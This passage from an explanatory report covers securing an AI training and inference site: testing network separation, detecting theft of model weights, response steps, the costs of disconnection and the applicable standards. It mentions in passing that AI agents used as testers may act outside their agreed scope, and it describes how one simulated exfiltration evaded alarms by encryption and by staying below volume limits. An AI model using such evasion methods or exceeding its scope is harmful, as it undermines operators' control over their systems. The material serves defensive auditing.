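The site blocked 99.7% of the forbidden connections but still failed the test. The 8 it left open came from one old exception that let a workstation log in to all 8 storage servers, so an intruder on that workstation could have taken the training data directly. A site must block every forbidden connection to pass, because a single opening may be enough for an intruder to reach the data.

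The 24 missing alerts should all have come from the inference servers, whose logs were going to an address that no longer existed. The firewall was working, but nobody would have known if one of those servers had tried to contact an intruder.

The copy that went unnoticed left the network encrypted and disguised as answers to customers. Encryption hid its label, and its daily volume stayed below the alarm limit. A limit of 4.8 GB a day would have caught it but would also have caused false alarms on busy days. An average detection time for the other four copies would hide this failure, so the report should give the number of copies missed and the slowest detection time. Even detecting all five copies would be weak evidence that the system works, since a system that catches only 55% of thefts has a 5% chance of doing so.

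### How often to test, and who should do it

If errors appear at random times, each lasts on average for half the interval between tests. That is 12 hours with nightly tests and about 45 days with quarterly ones. A reasonable schedule for the invented site would be:

- Every night: compare the rules, and try one port for each forbidden pair.
- Every month, between training jobs: try all the ports.
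- Every quarter: send out a marker file and practise disconnecting.
- Every year, and after a redesign: bring in outside testers.

Staff should also test the affected zones after anyone changes a firewall or switch, adds or replaces a server, adds a service, or reassigns a server to another tenant. In their guidance on AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise using both people and AI systems to test controls before relying on them. The agencies accept AI testers only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. That condition is sensible given the test machines left connected to the internet in 2026.

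NSA and partner agencies recommend using outside experts for audits and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Outsiders help because the people who wrote the rules tend to test only the routes they thought of. The site can save time by giving the testers an account on one workstation and one inference server, so they can test the separation without first having to break in.

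### The response, step by step

1. **Confirm.** Staff look for a second, independent record of the event, such as a firewall entry to match a process alert. They need a deadline, perhaps 15 minutes, after which they isolate the machine unless they have ruled out an attack. NIST, NSA and CISA advise setting the criteria and severity scores in advance.
2. **Isolate the server or zone.** Staff do this on the switches, out of the intruder's reach. They also have to end existing connections, since many firewalls apply a new rule only to new ones.
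3. **Cut inbound or outbound traffic.** The 2024 joint guidance already asked for a way to disconnect all inbound connections in a major incident. That stops a thief who is taking the weights as answers to requests, but not a program that opens its own connection to the outside. The site needs a separate switch for each direction.
4. **Replace keys.** Staff revoke the old keys at once but put new ones only on clean machines.
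5. **Preserve logs.** Staff copy the memory of the affected servers and stop all automatic deletion. At the invented site, this includes the daily destruction of the keys to 30-day-old conversations.
6. **Rebuild from verified copies.** Staff reinstall the servers, check their firmware, and restore models whose checksums match the records. They then repeat the tests of forbidden connections before reconnecting anything.

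NIST, NSA and CISA put collecting evidence before shutting down, which seems to conflict with this order. Staff can mostly avoid the conflict by isolating a server without turning it off, which preserves the contents of its memory. Continuously copying logs to a separate machine also helps. NSA and partner agencies recommend backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs.

Revoking keys is often slow because nobody has a full list of them. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on the work of Amazon's cloud incident team, which Saul leads. AI systems create many service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the lists responders use. Saul recommends recording what each one can access, which business function depends on it, who owns it and how to revoke it, then practising the revocation.

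Restoring a training job is harder because a matching checksum shows only that a checkpoint hasn't changed since the server saved it, and the intruder may already have been altering the job by then. If the intruder got in ten days before the alarm, the last trustworthy checkpoint is at least ten days old. Staff have to keep checkpoints long enough to go back that far, although the Foundation for American Innovation points out that each one is also a copy that a thief could take.

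### How much to disconnect

Responding to a false alarm can cause serious harm. Saul reports that operators often improvise during an incident and do more damage than the attacker, for example by isolating a database and taking down the whole service. Saul gives no figures in the talk, but a rough calculation for the invented site shows how much the choice of response matters.

Suppose each training server has eight GPUs, as in Lablup's cluster, and each GPU costs $3 an hour. The 24 servers then cost $576 an hour. The job saves a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes. An investigation takes four hours and finds nothing. If the job crashes, it loses those four hours, about 1.1 hours of work since the last checkpoint, and half an hour to restart.

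| What staff cut off | What stops | Cost of the false alarm | What a real intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer gateway server | Nothing, if the other can take the load | Very little | Use other hosts already taken over |
| One training server | The whole job | 5.6 hours of training, about $3,200 | Use other hosts already taken over |
| The training zone, from everything else | The job, but only at its next checkpoint | About 2.9 hours of training, $1,700 | Alter the job |
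| The whole site, from the internet | Answers to customers | 333,000 unanswered requests | Move around inside and sabotage training |

Isolating one training server disrupts training more than isolating all 24 together. Losing one server stops the whole job, but the job hardly needs the storage system between checkpoints, so staff can cut the zone's outside connections and let the job continue for about an hour on average while they investigate. This comparison assumes that the job waits for storage at the next checkpoint instead of crashing. If the alarm proves real, staff discard the work done since the intruder arrived.

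Disconnecting the whole site from the internet doesn't interrupt training, because the training servers need nothing from outside. It is the best first response to a suspected theft during a long training run, if the company can tolerate the lost requests. It may not help against suspected sabotage, since the intruder's program could already be inside.

The cost grows with the size of the cluster. At the same price, losing 5.6 hours on the 6,144 GPUs used in Beam's first training stage would cost about $103,000.

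Staff should disconnect when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that disconnecting would prevent and *C* the cost of a false alarm. If it would prevent a loss of $1 million, isolating a training server for $3,200 is worthwhile at any chance above 0.32%. But a detector that triggered this every day would waste 23% of the training time. Automatic disconnection therefore suits only alarms that are almost never false, such as a storage server trying to contact the internet.

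Someone also needs the authority to act at any hour. Saul recommends a decision tree for each component, listing the options, the effect of each on the business and the person who may accept that effect. At the invented site, the engineer on duty could be allowed to isolate the training zone or cut the internet link without further approval. Practising both between jobs would show how many seconds traffic continues after the order.

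### What an auditor can ask for

No finished standard specifically covers the security of AI data centres, as Guo and Tomlinson note in their draft for NIST. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that operators have to adapt ordinary data centre standards or invent their own controls. An auditor therefore has to combine several documents, most of which are voluntary.

The most complete is Guo, Licata and colleagues' *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, which NIST published in final form in May 2026. An overlay adapts a general list of security controls to one kind of system, in this case supercomputers. This one starts from NIST's list for systems of moderate importance and adds guidance or discussion to 60 controls.

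Those 60 are only part of the checklist. The draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) includes 287 controls from the moderate list and leaves those for network boundaries and incident response unchanged, so an auditor who checked only the tailored controls would miss both. The draft also leaves out penetration testing, so an auditor who wants outside tests has to ask for them separately. The final version may differ in these details.

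NIST's overlays for AI are at a much earlier stage. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST plans overlays for five uses, including AI agents and AI developers. It has published only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so there is nothing to audit against yet.

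In Europe, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) contains the standard EN 304 223, whose 13 principles cover subjects including infrastructure, supply chains, testing and monitoring. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The standard excludes systems that academics build only for research. Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation for the standard, so the standard binds an operator only if a contract or another rule adopts it.

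The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is tied to binding law. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The AI Act requires these providers to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure and to report serious incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can follow the code or show in another way that they comply. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

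The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the invented site's 192 training GPUs each did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, they would take about four years to reach that number, so the site's own model is probably exempt from these duties. Privacy law still applies to customers' conversations, and in Europe it can require the operator to report a leak within days.

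| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's supercomputer overlay | Final | Voluntary for companies, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST's overlays for AI | In preparation | Nobody yet |
| Guo and Tomlinson's analysis | Draft | Nobody |
| EN 304 223 | Final | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| EU code, security chapter | Final | Providers that signed it, as a way of complying with the AI Act |
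| EU AI Act, security duties | In force | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Joint guidance of 2024 and 2026 | Published | Nobody, it is advice |

Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the NIST draft, notes that US government contractors already have to apply NIST's general list of controls. It says the data centre guidance may enter contracts in the same way.

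An auditor can request much the same evidence whatever the legal basis. The codes in this table come from NIST's general list, and all of them appear in the 2025 draft of the overlay.

| Evidence | Control |
|---|---|
| The approved table of internal connections, with a reason for each | CA-9 |
| Live rules that refuse everything unlisted | SC-7(5) |
| A record of each change and the test that followed it | CM-3(2) |
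| Results of regular checks, including failures and repair dates | CA-7 |
| Times from the last disconnection drill | IR-3 |
| Proof that an intruder on a server can't alter its stored logs | AU-9 |
| A successful test of the backups | CP-9(1) |

The auditor can also ask a provider that signed the EU code for its safety and security framework. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories notify the EU's AI Office of the framework and reassess it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

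Documents alone can't show that the rules hold today, so an auditor can choose, without warning, ten pairs of machines that aren't allowed to connect and watch staff try to connect them. The auditor can then ask to see the resulting alerts. At the invented site, choosing one of the inference servers would have revealed within minutes that logs were missing.
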